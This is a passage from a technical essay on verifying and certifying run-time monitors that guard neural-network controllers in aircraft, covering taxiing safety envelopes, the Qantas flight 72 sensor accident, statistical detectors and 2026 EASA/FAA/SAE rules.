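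A published example shows why someone still needs to check both the specification and the generated code. An RTCA rule limits the bearing error to 0.8 degrees when the other aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away. The printed specification makes `requirement_4` true when the error is greater than 0.8, and raises the alarm when `requirement_4` is false. The alarm would therefore sound for acceptable errors but not for excessive ones.

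The Rust code printed for the bearing error is also faulty, because it doesn't match the formula in the comment above it. The comment gives arctan(370.4/(r − 370.4)), where r is the distance in metres, but the code computes 370.4/r − arctan(370.4). At 10 kilometres, the formula gives 0.038 radians and the code gives −1.53. Both faults may only be slips in preparing the figures, since the listings are simplified excerpts. A proof that compares code with specification, like CopilotVerifier's, would catch an error like the one in the bearing code but miss the inverted alarm, which only a review or a test against the English requirement could reveal.

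### Taxiing with a neural network

Unlike the Langley and Volocopter monitors, the protective layer in a Collins Aerospace demonstration was built around an actual neural network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a network that uses camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. Conventional monitors estimate the same distance from GPS, ordinary image processing and inertial sensors. A selector chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager orders the aircraft to continue, slow down or stop.

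The team deliberately trained the network badly, using only morning images, and then ran the system at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Slowing down gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway.

Collins generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, along with proofs that they were correct. Both consist mainly of decision logic, so they are as well suited to proof as `step_switch`. The proofs don't show that any of the distance estimates are accurate, and the estimates aren't fully independent. The GPS monitor adds up velocity measurements, so its error grows with time. The system resets it using the image-processing estimate. If worn paint or glare causes an error in that estimate, the reset could carry the error into the GPS estimate while the selector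 still works as specified.

Taxiing also makes recovery unusually easy, because an aircraft on the ground can stop. In flight, the recovery function has to keep the aircraft flying, so verifying it requires the numerical analysis that stopping avoids. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network they protect.

### Generated monitors and hand-written ACSL

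Stream languages suit conditions that develop over time. Dordowsky had to add a ghost variable to describe a counter hidden inside a C function, whereas a Copilot compiler creates the counter's memory itself, so its location is available to the verifier. Hand-written ACSL is more flexible because it can describe an existing C function, a pointer supplied by a caller or a recovery function that no stream language generated. WP's Float model can also be used to prove properties of the values that the arithmetic produces, and Airbus has a record of using ACSL in industry.

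The choice also affects tool qualification. If a tool such as CopilotVerifier proves every generated program against its specification, the applicant could presumably qualify that tool instead of the code generator, at TQL-4 or TQL-5. One monitor might use both methods, with generated code for the conditions over time and hand-written contracts for the input checks, the switch and the code that joins them.

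None of these projects obtained DO-333 credit for a monitor around a learned function on a certified aircraft. The Langley drones were experimental, Volocopter's monitors advised a remote pilot, and Collins built a demonstration. Scott and colleagues say there are few successful deployments of formal methods in safety-critical practice. A manufacturer may have obtained such credit elsewhere without it being publicly known, because companies seldom publish their certification evidence.

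## Whether a correct monitor keeps the aircraft safe

An applicant could prove every function in the protective layer correct, and the aircraft could still run off the runway. The monitor might enforce the wrong limit or receive wrong position data.

### A taxiing monitor with the wrong threshold

In an invented example, a network steers an aircraft along a runway, and the aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. It is moving at 10 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees towards the edge. When the monitor trips, 0.5 seconds pass before the nosewheel responds, counting delays in the sensors, the computer and the steering. The recovery function then turns the aircraft back on a circle with a radius of 50 metres.

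The aircraft keeps moving towards the edge in both phases:

- During the delay, it drifts sideways by 10 × 0.5 × sin 10° = 0.87 metres.
- During the turn, it moves out by another R(1 − cos θ) = 50 × (1 − cos 10°) = 0.76 metres before it is parallel to the centreline.

The monitor must therefore trip at 10 − 0.87 − 0.76 = 8.37 metres. Part of its contract could be:

```c
/*@ assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result != 0 ==>
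      \is_finite(y) && \is_finite(th) &&
      \abs(y) <= 8.37 && \abs(th) <= 0.1745;
*/
int may_continue(float y, float th);
```

Here `y` is the deviation in metres and `th` is the heading error in radians; 0.1745 radians is just under 10 degrees. If the requirement had given 10 metres instead of 8.37, WP would prove the matching code just as easily. The aircraft would then reach 11.63 metres even though the code was correct.

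The right threshold depends on facts that don't appear in the contract. Each row below changes one of them:

| Change to the example | Latest safe trip point |
|---|---|
| None | 8.37 m |
| A crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways at 0.3 m/s | 7.93 m |
| The surface is wet, and the tightest turn has a radius of 100 m | 7.61 m |
| The network steers towards the edge on a 50 m radius during the delay | 7.01 m |
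| The heading error is 20 degrees | 5.27 m |
| The recovery function brakes at 2 m/s² without turning | 4.79 m |

The network still steers the aircraft during the half-second delay. A designer who calculates the drift from the current heading is therefore assuming that the network won't make the drift worse in that time, but the monitor is there because the network can't be relied on to steer safely.

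The lowest threshold in the table would be safe in all six cases, but the monitor would then trip more often when nothing was wrong. The monitor could instead calculate the threshold from the measured speed and heading, but it would still need an input indicating whether the runway was wet.

Someone also has to choose the 10-metre limit. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) analyses a similar taxiing system and separates the hazard, exceeding the allowed offset, from the accident it could lead to, running off the side of the runway. The allowed offset has to be small enough that an aircraft exceeding it still has room before the runway edge. Published studies use very different figures. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing required TaxiNet, its experimental network for estimating an aircraft's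 position from a wing-mounted camera, to track the centreline to within 1.5 metres. For tests that started up to 8 metres off the centreline, the researchers relaxed this by giving the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* used 40 feet, about 12 metres, for a similar network.

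### The states from which recovery still works

In general, the safe envelope must lie inside the set of states from which the recovery function can still succeed, with enough margin to cover the delay before the recovery function takes over.

The safe set C_S in the wingman example was invariant, meaning that the aircraft never leaves it under a given controller. The viability kernel is the largest set that any permitted controller could make safe. Outside it, the aircraft will eventually break the rule, whatever the controller does.

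The recoverable set is usually smaller, because it belongs to one particular recovery function. It contains the states from which that function keeps the aircraft within its limits until it reaches a place where it can stay indefinitely, which Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set. For a taxiing aircraft it can be a standstill, and for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight, a circle clear of terrain. The sets nest like this:

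envelope ⊆ recoverable set ⊆ viability kernel ⊆ constraint set

Changing the recovery function changes the recoverable set, even if the monitor stays the same. In the table, replacing the turn with straight-line braking moves the trip point from 8.37 to 4.79 metres. A monitor proved for the aircraft that turns would be unsafe on the one that brakes.

For the turn, the recoverable set has a short proof. Let y be the deviation towards the edge, θ the heading error and v the speed. During the turn, y changes at the rate v sin θ and θ at the rate −v/R. Now consider the quantity

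q = y + R(1 − cos θ)

Its rate of change is v sin θ + R sin θ × (−v/R), which is zero, so q stays constant throughout the turn. Since R(1 − cos θ) is never negative, y can never exceed q. If q is at most 10 when the turn begins, the aircraft stays within 10 metres. Adding the drift during a delay of T seconds gives the envelope:

y + vT sin θ + R(1 − cos θ) ≤ 10

Hobbs and colleagues get the same turn term by solving the equations of motion for a vehicle whose speed and turning radius are both 1.

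### Proving that the envelope is safe

A taxiing aircraft with a monitor is a hybrid system, meaning that it combines continuous motion with sudden switches between controllers. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover from Carnegie Mellon University, is designed for such systems. The engineer writes the control decisions and the differential equations as a single program and proves statements about every possible run of it. For the taxiing example, the statement would be roughly

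E → [coast for up to T; turn for any time while θ ≥ 0] y ≤ 10

where E is the envelope inequality and the square brackets mean "after every run of". The prover can use the constant quantity q without solving the equations, much as WP uses a loop invariant. The engineer can leave v, T and R as symbols, so one theorem covers both the dry and the wet runway.

This theorem shows that the aircraft stays within 10 metres if the monitor trips whenever E is false, and the WP proof shows that the code does trip then. WP and KeYmaera X don't share definitions, so somebody still has to check that those in the two proofs agree. If the theorem is about the centre of the aircraft but the 10-metre limit applies to its outer wheel, that wheel can cross the limit even though both proofs are valid.

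Many systems have no convenient constant like q. Reachability analysis handles them numerically, by working backwards from the forbidden states to find every state that leads to one. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) applied this to TaxiNet. The researchers divided sideways position, distance along the runway and heading into 101 values each, giving just over a million combinations. For each combination, they used a flight simulator to generate the camera's image and worked out how the aircraft would steer. Repeating the analysis with perfect position data showed that the vision system caused extra failures mainly near the edges of the runway, where a monitor has the least room to correct them.

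The same method can calculate the recoverable set of a conventional recovery function, and it needs no images if the function doesn't use a camera. But the computation required rises steeply with each added variable. Adding speed at the same resolution would increase the grid to 104 million points. The result is also a numerical approximation, so a proof would need a bound on its error.

Both methods prove properties of equations that model the aircraft. For taxiing, the equations assume a certain tyre grip, steering rate and crosswind. For flight, they assume aerodynamic data that ice on the wings can invalidate, gusts up to some maximum strength, and actuators that move as fast as specified and don't jam. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model is invalid if the real system deviates significantly from the model. Engineers can prove the theorem for a range of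 winds and responses instead of single values, but the wider the range, the smaller the envelope they can prove safe.

Software on the aircraft can also compare the aircraft's actual motion with the model, and methods exist for generating such checks from a KeYmaera X proof. These checks would be of limited use for the wet runway, because in normal taxiing the aircraft never turns as tightly as it can. The first sign that it can't manage a 50-metre radius may therefore come during the recovery itself.

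The monitor also needs to look far enough ahead, because it observes the aircraft only at intervals. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, prove that a monitor which samples every ε seconds warns in time if it looks 2ε + h seconds ahead, where h is the time needed for a safe response. The 2ε is needed because computing a verdict can take up to one interval, and the verdict must then hold until the next one arrives. The turn in the taxiing example takes 0.87 seconds, so a monitor that samples every 0.1 seconds would have to look at least 1.07 seconds ahead, and further if the steering lags.

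Henzinger and colleagues designed their monitor for a harder case, where the function that defines the safe set is itself a neural network. Verifying such a function over all states may be impractical, so their monitor checks it only over the region the system could reach within the look-ahead time. They tried this on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The monitor still needs a reliable bound on that region, which again comes from a model of the motion.

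### False data on Qantas flight 72

All these calculations use the true position and heading, but the monitor has only measurements. If the position can be wrong by 1 metre and the heading by 2 degrees, the taxiing monitor must trip at a measured 6.86 metres instead of 8.37. A margin like this works for small errors but not for a failed sensor.

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The movement threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes the accident to a combination of false data from one sensor unit and a checking algorithm that could not handle the pattern in which the data arrived.

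The data concerned the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls. Three units measured it, and the flight control computers processed the values as follows:

1. Every 40 milliseconds, they compared the three values. If one differed from the middle value by more than a threshold for over a second, they ignored that unit for the rest of the flight.
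2. For steering the aircraft, they normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and limited how fast it could change.
3. If unit 1 or 2 departed too far from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
4. When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the current average once, without comparing it with unit 3 and without limiting the change.

Unit 1 began sending short bursts of false values. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation in which the true angle was 2.3 degrees and unit 1 sent 50.6. The first false value started the 1.2-second wait but was too brief for the computers to reject the unit. A second false value was present just as the wait ended, and the computers accepted an average of about 26 degrees, so they moved the elevators 10 degrees to push the nose down. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

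Much of that command came from the aircraft's stall protection, which is itself a kind of protective layer, made of conventional code that overrides the pilot when a measurement crosses a limit. The accident shows how dangerous an unnecessary intervention can be. False alarms can also leave an aircraft unprotected later, because pilots may switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one F-16 pilot expected a single unneeded pull-up by Auto GCAS to make pilots do this.

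The software did what its designers intended. They had introduced the 1.2-second wait after a test flight in December 1991, when two sensors on the same side of the aircraft were briefly wrong and the older algorithm rejected the correct one. Each computer had two channels that checked each other, and separate teams wrote the software for each channel. But both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels had the flaw. The safety assessment had identified the danger of a dive that the crew could not counteract, but it listed only two units failing at once as a cause.

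A proof might have caught this, depending on the requirement. The code would have met a contract that only described the four steps. If the requirement had been that no fault in a single unit can change the angle used for steering by more than a few degrees, an attempt to prove it would have failed, and a model checker could have printed the two false values 1.2 seconds apart.

ATSB, however, doubts that a broader requirement would necessarily have led to more analysis. It also thinks that automated safety analysis would probably have missed the pattern, because such analysis starts from known equipment failures. This second objection doesn't apply to a proof that allows the faulty unit to send any value in any cycle. ATSB concludes that the designers could probably have found the flaw by systematically examining every type of input in each mode, especially at the transitions between modes.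 This is feasible for one small algorithm, though not for a whole flight control system.

The flaw affected an aircraft's path only once in over 28 million flight hours, so testing had little chance of finding it. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm. ATSB (2011) records that Airbus also added what it learned about patterns of false data to its guidance for designers.

### Monitors that use the network's camera

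The A330 had three units to compare, but a camera-based system may have much less to compare. If worn or snow-covered markings cause errors in the network's output, they can also cause errors in a monitor that looks for the centreline in the same image, even if the monitor's code is conventional.

He and Schumann's NASA studies show how hard it is to avoid this dependence. Their monitor checks about 30 rules while a network guides an aircraft along a runway. None of the monitor's inputs gives the aircraft's true position. He and Schumann don't treat its navigation signal, such as GPS, as verified, and several rules use the network's own estimates. One rule forbids the aircraft from being near the right-hand edge and pointing right for more than 10 seconds. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, the monitor will find this rule satisfied even if the aircraft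 leaves the runway.

The 10 seconds also look too long. An aircraft moving at 5 metres per second with a heading error of 10 degrees drifts 8.7 metres off course in that time. The 10-second figure may be only an illustration.

Other rules come from statistics. He and Schumann ran the system repeatedly in a flight simulator, at about three minutes per run, and used a statistical model to choose each new test near the estimated boundary between success and failure. One network was trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It worked well around noon but failed after about 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway in front of the camera. The resulting rule allows operation only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. Code that compares a clock with two constants is trivial to prove correct, but shadows also depend on the season, latitude and runway direction, so the constants might be wrong at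 another airport or in another month.

They also simulated dirt on the lens. One network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image, while a second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. The monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in a critical area. In a shorter version of the study, He and Schumann propose a similar rule for blurred images, under which the monitor switches if the blur has exceeded a threshold for at least 10 seconds, the time is after 11 a.m. and the second network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. They argue that simple, trustworthy code can measure blur. The rest of the rule consists of timers and comparisons much like `update_trip`. The claim that the second network works better above the blur threshold needs statistical evidence.

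### Detectors of unfamiliar images

Shadows, dirt and blur are anticipated problems. A more general approach is to detect any image unlike the training data. The taxiing demonstration at Collins Aerospace included such a detector, which Cofer describes as a confidence monitor. The system used it to determine when it could resume normal taxiing after slowing down or stopping.

A detector for unfamiliar images usually calculates a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. An engineer can prove that the comparison is correct and that a NaN score counts as unfamiliar. But engineers can only measure how often unfamiliar images score above the threshold, because nobody has a formula for "unfamiliar" that a proof could use. If the detector catches all 300 unfamiliar images in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This limit applies only to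 the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test.

Lowering the detector's threshold catches more unfamiliar images but causes more false alarms. At 10 images per second, a detector that wrongly rejects one familiar image in a thousand raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Requiring several rejections in a row would reduce false alarms but add the same delay as a persistence counter.

A monitor can use a statistical bound on the network's error instead of accepting or rejecting each image. One technique, conformal prediction, calculates this bound from images for which the true position is known. With 199 such images, engineers rank the network's errors from smallest to largest. The error on a new image from the same conditions then has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 190th error. If the 190th error is 1.2 metres, the taxiing monitor could trip at 7.17 metres instead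 of 8.37, ignoring heading errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) studies protective layers based on this technique, using a simulated taxiing task as an example.

The arithmetic in such a monitor can be proved correct like any other, but the error may exceed the bound in up to one image in 20. Successive images are also very similar, so if glare causes a large error in one, the next ten may have a large error too. The 95% guarantee no longer holds if conditions differ from those in which the 199 images were taken.

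Researchers can also measure the whole system statistically. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models TaxiNet, the controller and the aircraft as a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with a certain probability. Its main difficulty is modelling the camera and the network. *SAVER* (2024) uses random simulations instead. A Cessna starts 5 metres from the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees, and random noise degrades the images. The aim is to be within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres of taxiing. The number of runs comes from a standard inequality:

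n ≥ ln(2/β) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.001, n is 381 runs, enough for 99.9% confidence that the observed share of runs finishing within any given distance is within 10 percentage points of the true share. The aircraft's likelihood of reaching the target was below the required 90%. Reducing ε to 0.001 would take 3.8 million runs, and even then the result would hold only for that kind of noise.

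Whatever the method, the designers need to state what the monitor assumes about its sensors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends putting these assumptions, such as those about image quality and lighting, into a written contract for each interface between a network and conventional code. It also recommends that a component report "unknown" when an assumption fails, instead of passing on a doubtful estimate as fact. For `may_continue`, this would mean adding an input that indicates whether the position is valid and returning 0 if it isn't. WP could prove that the function responds correctly to this input, but not that the input itself is correct.

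### Landing by camera alone

An aircraft cannot stop when it is about to land at an airfield with no radio landing guidance and is using a neural network to find the runway from camera images.

The obvious recovery is a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again. Conventional code can fly one using measurements of attitude, airspeed and height, without knowing exactly where the runway is. But the go-around has to start high enough. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 3.5 metres per second, takes one second to respond, and then accelerates upwards at 2 metres per second squared. It loses 3.5 + 3.5²/(2 × 2) = 6.6 metres before it starts to climb. If the network fails below that height, about two seconds before touchdown, the aircraft will hit the ground regardless of the monitor's output.

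Climbing away also only postpones the problem, because the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel as a safety constraint in a spacecraft example, and the same constraint applies here. A go-around then leads to a recoverable state only if the aircraft can still reach a runway where it can land without the camera, for example by radio guidance or with a pilot who can see the ground. If the camera is the only means of landing anywhere within range, the recoverable set is empty.

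The monitor must also be able to detect when the network is wrong. If it had a second position source accurate enough for landing, the aircraft could use that source instead of the network. A less accurate source can still help. On a wide runway, a position accurate to within 5 metres can reveal that an approach is 30 metres off to the side, while the network handles the final few metres. That position would not reveal a smaller error that still puts one wheel on the grass.

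Designers can avoid part of this problem by restricting where the aircraft may fly, for example by requiring enough fuel to reach an airport with conventional landing guidance. The recovery function can then divert the aircraft to that airport, but the restriction doesn't cover the last seconds before touchdown. For those seconds, the applicant needs evidence that the network itself is reliable enough, which a proof of the monitor doesn't provide.

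## What a proved monitor allows an applicant to claim

Even if the safe envelope is correct and the recovery function works throughout the flight, the network still needs a design assurance level. Researchers have shown how a network could meet the objectives at Level D, but there is no accepted way of doing so at Level A. A proved monitor is therefore most useful if it lets the safety assessors give the network a lower level.

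### How a monitor can lower the network's level

Safety assessors assign levels under ARP4754B, SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft systems (ED-79B in Europe). They start with functions, such as steering along a taxiway, and then assign levels to the items that perform them, such as a piece of software. If an error in one item could cause a catastrophic failure by itself, that item gets Level A. If the failure requires errors in two or more independent items, the assessors have two options:

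| Worst failure condition | One item alone can cause it | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One item at A, the others at C or higher | Two items at B, any others at C or higher |
| Hazardous | B | One item at B, the others at D or higher | Two items at C, any others at D or higher |

In the wingman example, a collision can occur only if the network commands it and the protective layer fails to block it. Under option 1, the layer is at Level A and the network can be at Level C. Option 2 puts both at Level B, which doesn't help much because EASA won't initially accept a network at that level.

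The network doesn't automatically qualify for Level C, though, because its level must also match the worst effect of its own errors while the layer is working. If the network's output swung between the two extremes that `limit_pitch` allows, it could injure passengers without exceeding a limit. The assessors might classify that as hazardous, which would put the network at Level B.

The items must also be independent in two ways. Functional independence means that they have different requirements, so one wrong requirement is unlikely to affect both. Development independence means that their designs differ enough to make a shared mistake unlikely. A network and a hand-written monitor can share an easily overlooked source of error even when they appear to have both kinds of independence. If engineers train the network in a simulator and calculate the safe envelope from the same simulator's aerodynamic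 model, an error in that model affects both the network and the monitor.

DO-178C has its own passage on safety monitoring. It allows the monitored software to have the level that corresponds to losing its function, instead of the level for a wrong output. If losing a taxiing network only means that the aircraft stops and waits for a tug, that could be Level D. In return, the applicant has to establish three things about the monitor:

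- It has the level of the worst failure of the function it monitors.
- It detects the faults it is meant to detect, under all necessary conditions.
- The failure that causes the hazard cannot also disable the monitor.

A proof of the code supports the second point, but only for faults that are visible in the monitor's inputs. Partitioning supports the third.

If the assessors class running off the taxiway as hazardous, the monitor would be at Level B and the network could be at Level D. For a catastrophic failure, ARP4754B keeps the network at Level C or higher, even if losing the network would have only a minor effect.

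Nagarajan and colleagues describe a draft of F3269, the ASTM standard for run-time assurance, in which the protective components need the same level as the function they bound, so a Level A function needs a Level A monitor, switch and recovery function. The published version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), leaves their levels to the safety assessment. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, and allows a network for which the applicant may have no DO-178C evidence. ARP4754B would still require Level C evidence if the failure could be catastrophic. This difference may not matter for a small drone over empty fields, but the maker of an airliner would have to settle it with the authority.

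F3269 also includes a test, called coverage, for whether the protection is complete. Wherever the network may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. The designers must fill any gap or forbid the network to operate there. In the camera landing, the last 6.6 metres before touchdown would be such a gap.

### A possibly perfect monitor

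ARP4754B's options reflect engineers' collective judgement. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) provides a calculation instead.

Suppose the network issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one dangerous situation in 1,000. Glare may cause both to fail at the same time. If most of the monitor's misses happen in glare, it might miss half of the network's failures. Both would then fail once in 20,000 hours, rather than the once in 10 million hours obtained by multiplying the two figures.

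Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing the monitor's failure rate with the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that it has some fault that could make it miss a dangerous command. A perfect monitor never misses one, so both can fail only if the monitor is imperfect:

P(both fail) = P(both fail | monitor imperfect) × P(monitor imperfect)

≤ P(network fails | monitor imperfect) × P(monitor imperfect)

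= P(network fails) × P(monitor imperfect)

The second line assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every failure of the network. The last line holds because a fault in the finished monitor does not affect how often the network fails. The argument does not require the monitor and the network to fail in different situations.

With a network that fails once in 10,000 hours and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is

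10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is one failure in 10 million hours, 100 times the 10⁻⁹ per hour expected for a catastrophic failure. To close the gap, the applicant could show that the network fails only once in a million hours. At 95% confidence, that takes about 3 million hours of testing without a failure, compared with 30,000 hours for the original figure. The applicant could instead argue that the chance of an imperfect monitor is only 1 in 100,000, but this would be hard to defend because nobody has a record of 100,000 comparable monitors from which to count the imperfect ones.

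The network's own quality still affects the bound. If the network issued a dangerous command every hour, the same monitor would guarantee only 10⁻³ per hour.

Both inputs are partly judgements, and one misunderstanding can make both too optimistic. If the team misjudges how slippery a wet runway gets, the network will fail more often than expected and the envelope may be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a separate term for the chance that the assessors are badly wrong about both channels. Because this term is added rather than multiplied, even a one-in-a-million chance of such a mistake could outweigh the 10⁻⁷.

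### What the code proof contributes

A monitor can be imperfect because of its requirements, its code or the translation into an executable. These invented figures show how a proof might change the total:

| Source of imperfection | Chance without proof | Chance with proof |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong requirement or envelope | 5 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Code that does not meet the requirement | 4 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
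| Error in the compiler or a library | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total, at most | 10 in 10,000 | 6.1 in 10,000 |

The proof almost eliminates the second row, but the bound only falls from 10⁻⁷ to 6.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Writing the contract may also reduce the first row a little, because it can expose an ambiguous requirement, as it did for Dordowsky. To lower the bound much further, the applicant has to work on the envelope.

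A monitor with a perfect design can also fail because its hardware fails. Suppose the hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours, and the crew tests the monitor before each five-hour flight. At a random moment in the flight, the chance that it has already failed is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplied by the network's 10⁻⁴ per hour, this gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which exceeds the target even without counting design errors. A second copy of the monitor would reduce the risk from hardware failure, but not from a mistake that both copies share.

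An applicant couldn't simply enter the 10⁻⁷ in the safety assessment, which puts numbers on hardware faults but relies on assurance levels for software errors. DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not give it a failure rate, so assessors can't use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. The calculation is more useful as a check on the levels. It shows how a Level A monitor could make up for a Level C network, and how far the pair might still fall short.

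### Needless trips

A monitor can also intervene when the network is right, just as the stall protection on Qantas flight 72 intervened needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate failure with its own probability. A proof can rule out trips that the requirement forbids, but only if the contract specifies when the monitor must *not* trip. However, most needless trips would probably come from a wide safety margin in the requirement itself.

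How often this is allowed to happen depends on how serious the consequences are. For large airliners, the usual limits are 10⁻³ per flight hour for a minor failure condition, 10⁻⁵ for a major one and 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one. Slowing down needlessly on a taxiway would probably be minor, while a needless dive that throws people against the ceiling would be at least hazardous.

These limits are strict for a monitor that runs many times a second. A detector that checks ten images a second for unfamiliar content makes 36,000 decisions an hour. To cause no more than 10⁻⁵ needless trips per hour, it could wrongly reject only one image in 3.6 billion. If it tripped only after rejecting three images in a row, it could wrongly reject about one in 1,500, provided the errors were independent. Successive images are nearly identical, so the real requirement lies between these two rates.

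The switch's behavior after a trip also matters. The detector in the earlier example raised a false alarm every 100 seconds. With `step_switch`, which can return control after one second, the recovery function would fly about 1% of the time, but the aircraft would change controllers twice every 100 seconds. If the switch latched until landing, the network would fly for an average of 100 seconds of a two-hour flight, and the recovery function would fly the remaining 98.6% of the flight.

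A recovery function that only levels the wings and climbs can't follow a route, keep clear of traffic or land. Losing the network would therefore be a serious failure, which undermines the case for giving it a lower software level under DO-178C's rule. The applicant could build a recovery function that can complete the flight, but that would be a conventional autopilot at Level A. The network would then be worth including only if it offered some other benefit, such as saving fuel or flying more smoothly.

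Needless trips can also happen to many aircraft at once. If fog triggers the same detector in every aircraft approaching an airport, they will all go around within minutes of each other. An average rate per flight hour would not show this clustering.

### The rules in December 2026

The authorities have not finished their rules for neural networks:

| Document | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024; guidance only | Machine learning that assists people or works with them |
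| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation |
| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | General standards for AI that assists people or works with them |
| FAA roadmap | 2024; principles only | AI in aviation generally |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Networks trained offline on labelled examples, up to Level C |

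EASA's position on monitors is the most developed but also ambiguous. Its concept paper has a separate chapter on "AI safety risk mitigation", for cases where the evidence about a network leaves too much risk. One option is to monitor the network's output and switch to a conventional backup. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, EASA allows no reduction in level simply because a network is part of a larger system. This clearly rules out treating a network as harmless because it is a small component, but it is less clear whether it also rules out a reduction based on an independent monitor. If it does, a network that could cause a catastrophe without its monitor would stay at Level A.

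In a paper for a regulators' conference in September, EASA (2026) writes that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. An applicant could argue that a monitor reduces this reliance. EASA also suggests in the paper that a ground-based AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A monitor only partly resembles such a check, because it checks that a command is safe enough to allow, not that it is the right command.

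Proposed Issue 03 covers applications whose human user may be remote or absent, according to EASA's announcement (2026). An unsigned blog post about it, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would stand in for the human supervisor. The post also reports that an AI system could earn a one-level reduction for making operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Having a monitor would not in itself earn that reduction.

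The rulemaking proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, and EASA expects it to maintain the current level of safety. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had not yet answered the comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Until then, an applicant in Europe has to agree project-specific conditions with EASA.

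The FAA also decides case by case, through documents called issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the seven principles in the FAA's roadmap, none of which states how much credit a monitor earns. The roadmap favours starting with less critical functions and with networks that no longer learn once in service. This would exclude, for now, the autopilot in F3269's appendix, which learns in flight, although an FAA specialist contributed that example. The Collins network that recommends cruising altitudes got no relief for being only one component of a larger system.

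In meetings with industry, the FAA has also said that it wants to know, among other things, the network's expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A monitor doesn't supply any of this evidence, but it might allow an applicant to set a less demanding error requirement.

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing ARP6983/ED-324, which is meant to become the common standard on both sides of the Atlantic. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The target then was June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

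The draft leaves the system safety process largely unchanged, so credit for a monitor would have to come through ARP4754B. Under option 1, ARP4754B allows a network with a Level A monitor to be as low as Level C, and the draft covers networks up to Level C. On paper, the two documents therefore allow a network in a function whose failure could be catastrophic. An authority would still have to agree that the monitor justifies the lower level, and Agogino and colleagues leave open how to determine or adjust a network's criticality.

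The first issue also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. This is a common way to train a controller, so the standard might not cover the learned controllers that most need a monitor. EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of the gap in June 2027.

### A case for military approval

In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) studied a comparable problem under MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Their design puts a limiter with barrier conditions between a neural controller and the aircraft. They searched the handbook's sections on system safety and on computer systems and software for criteria that such a design could not easily meet with the handbook's usual methods.

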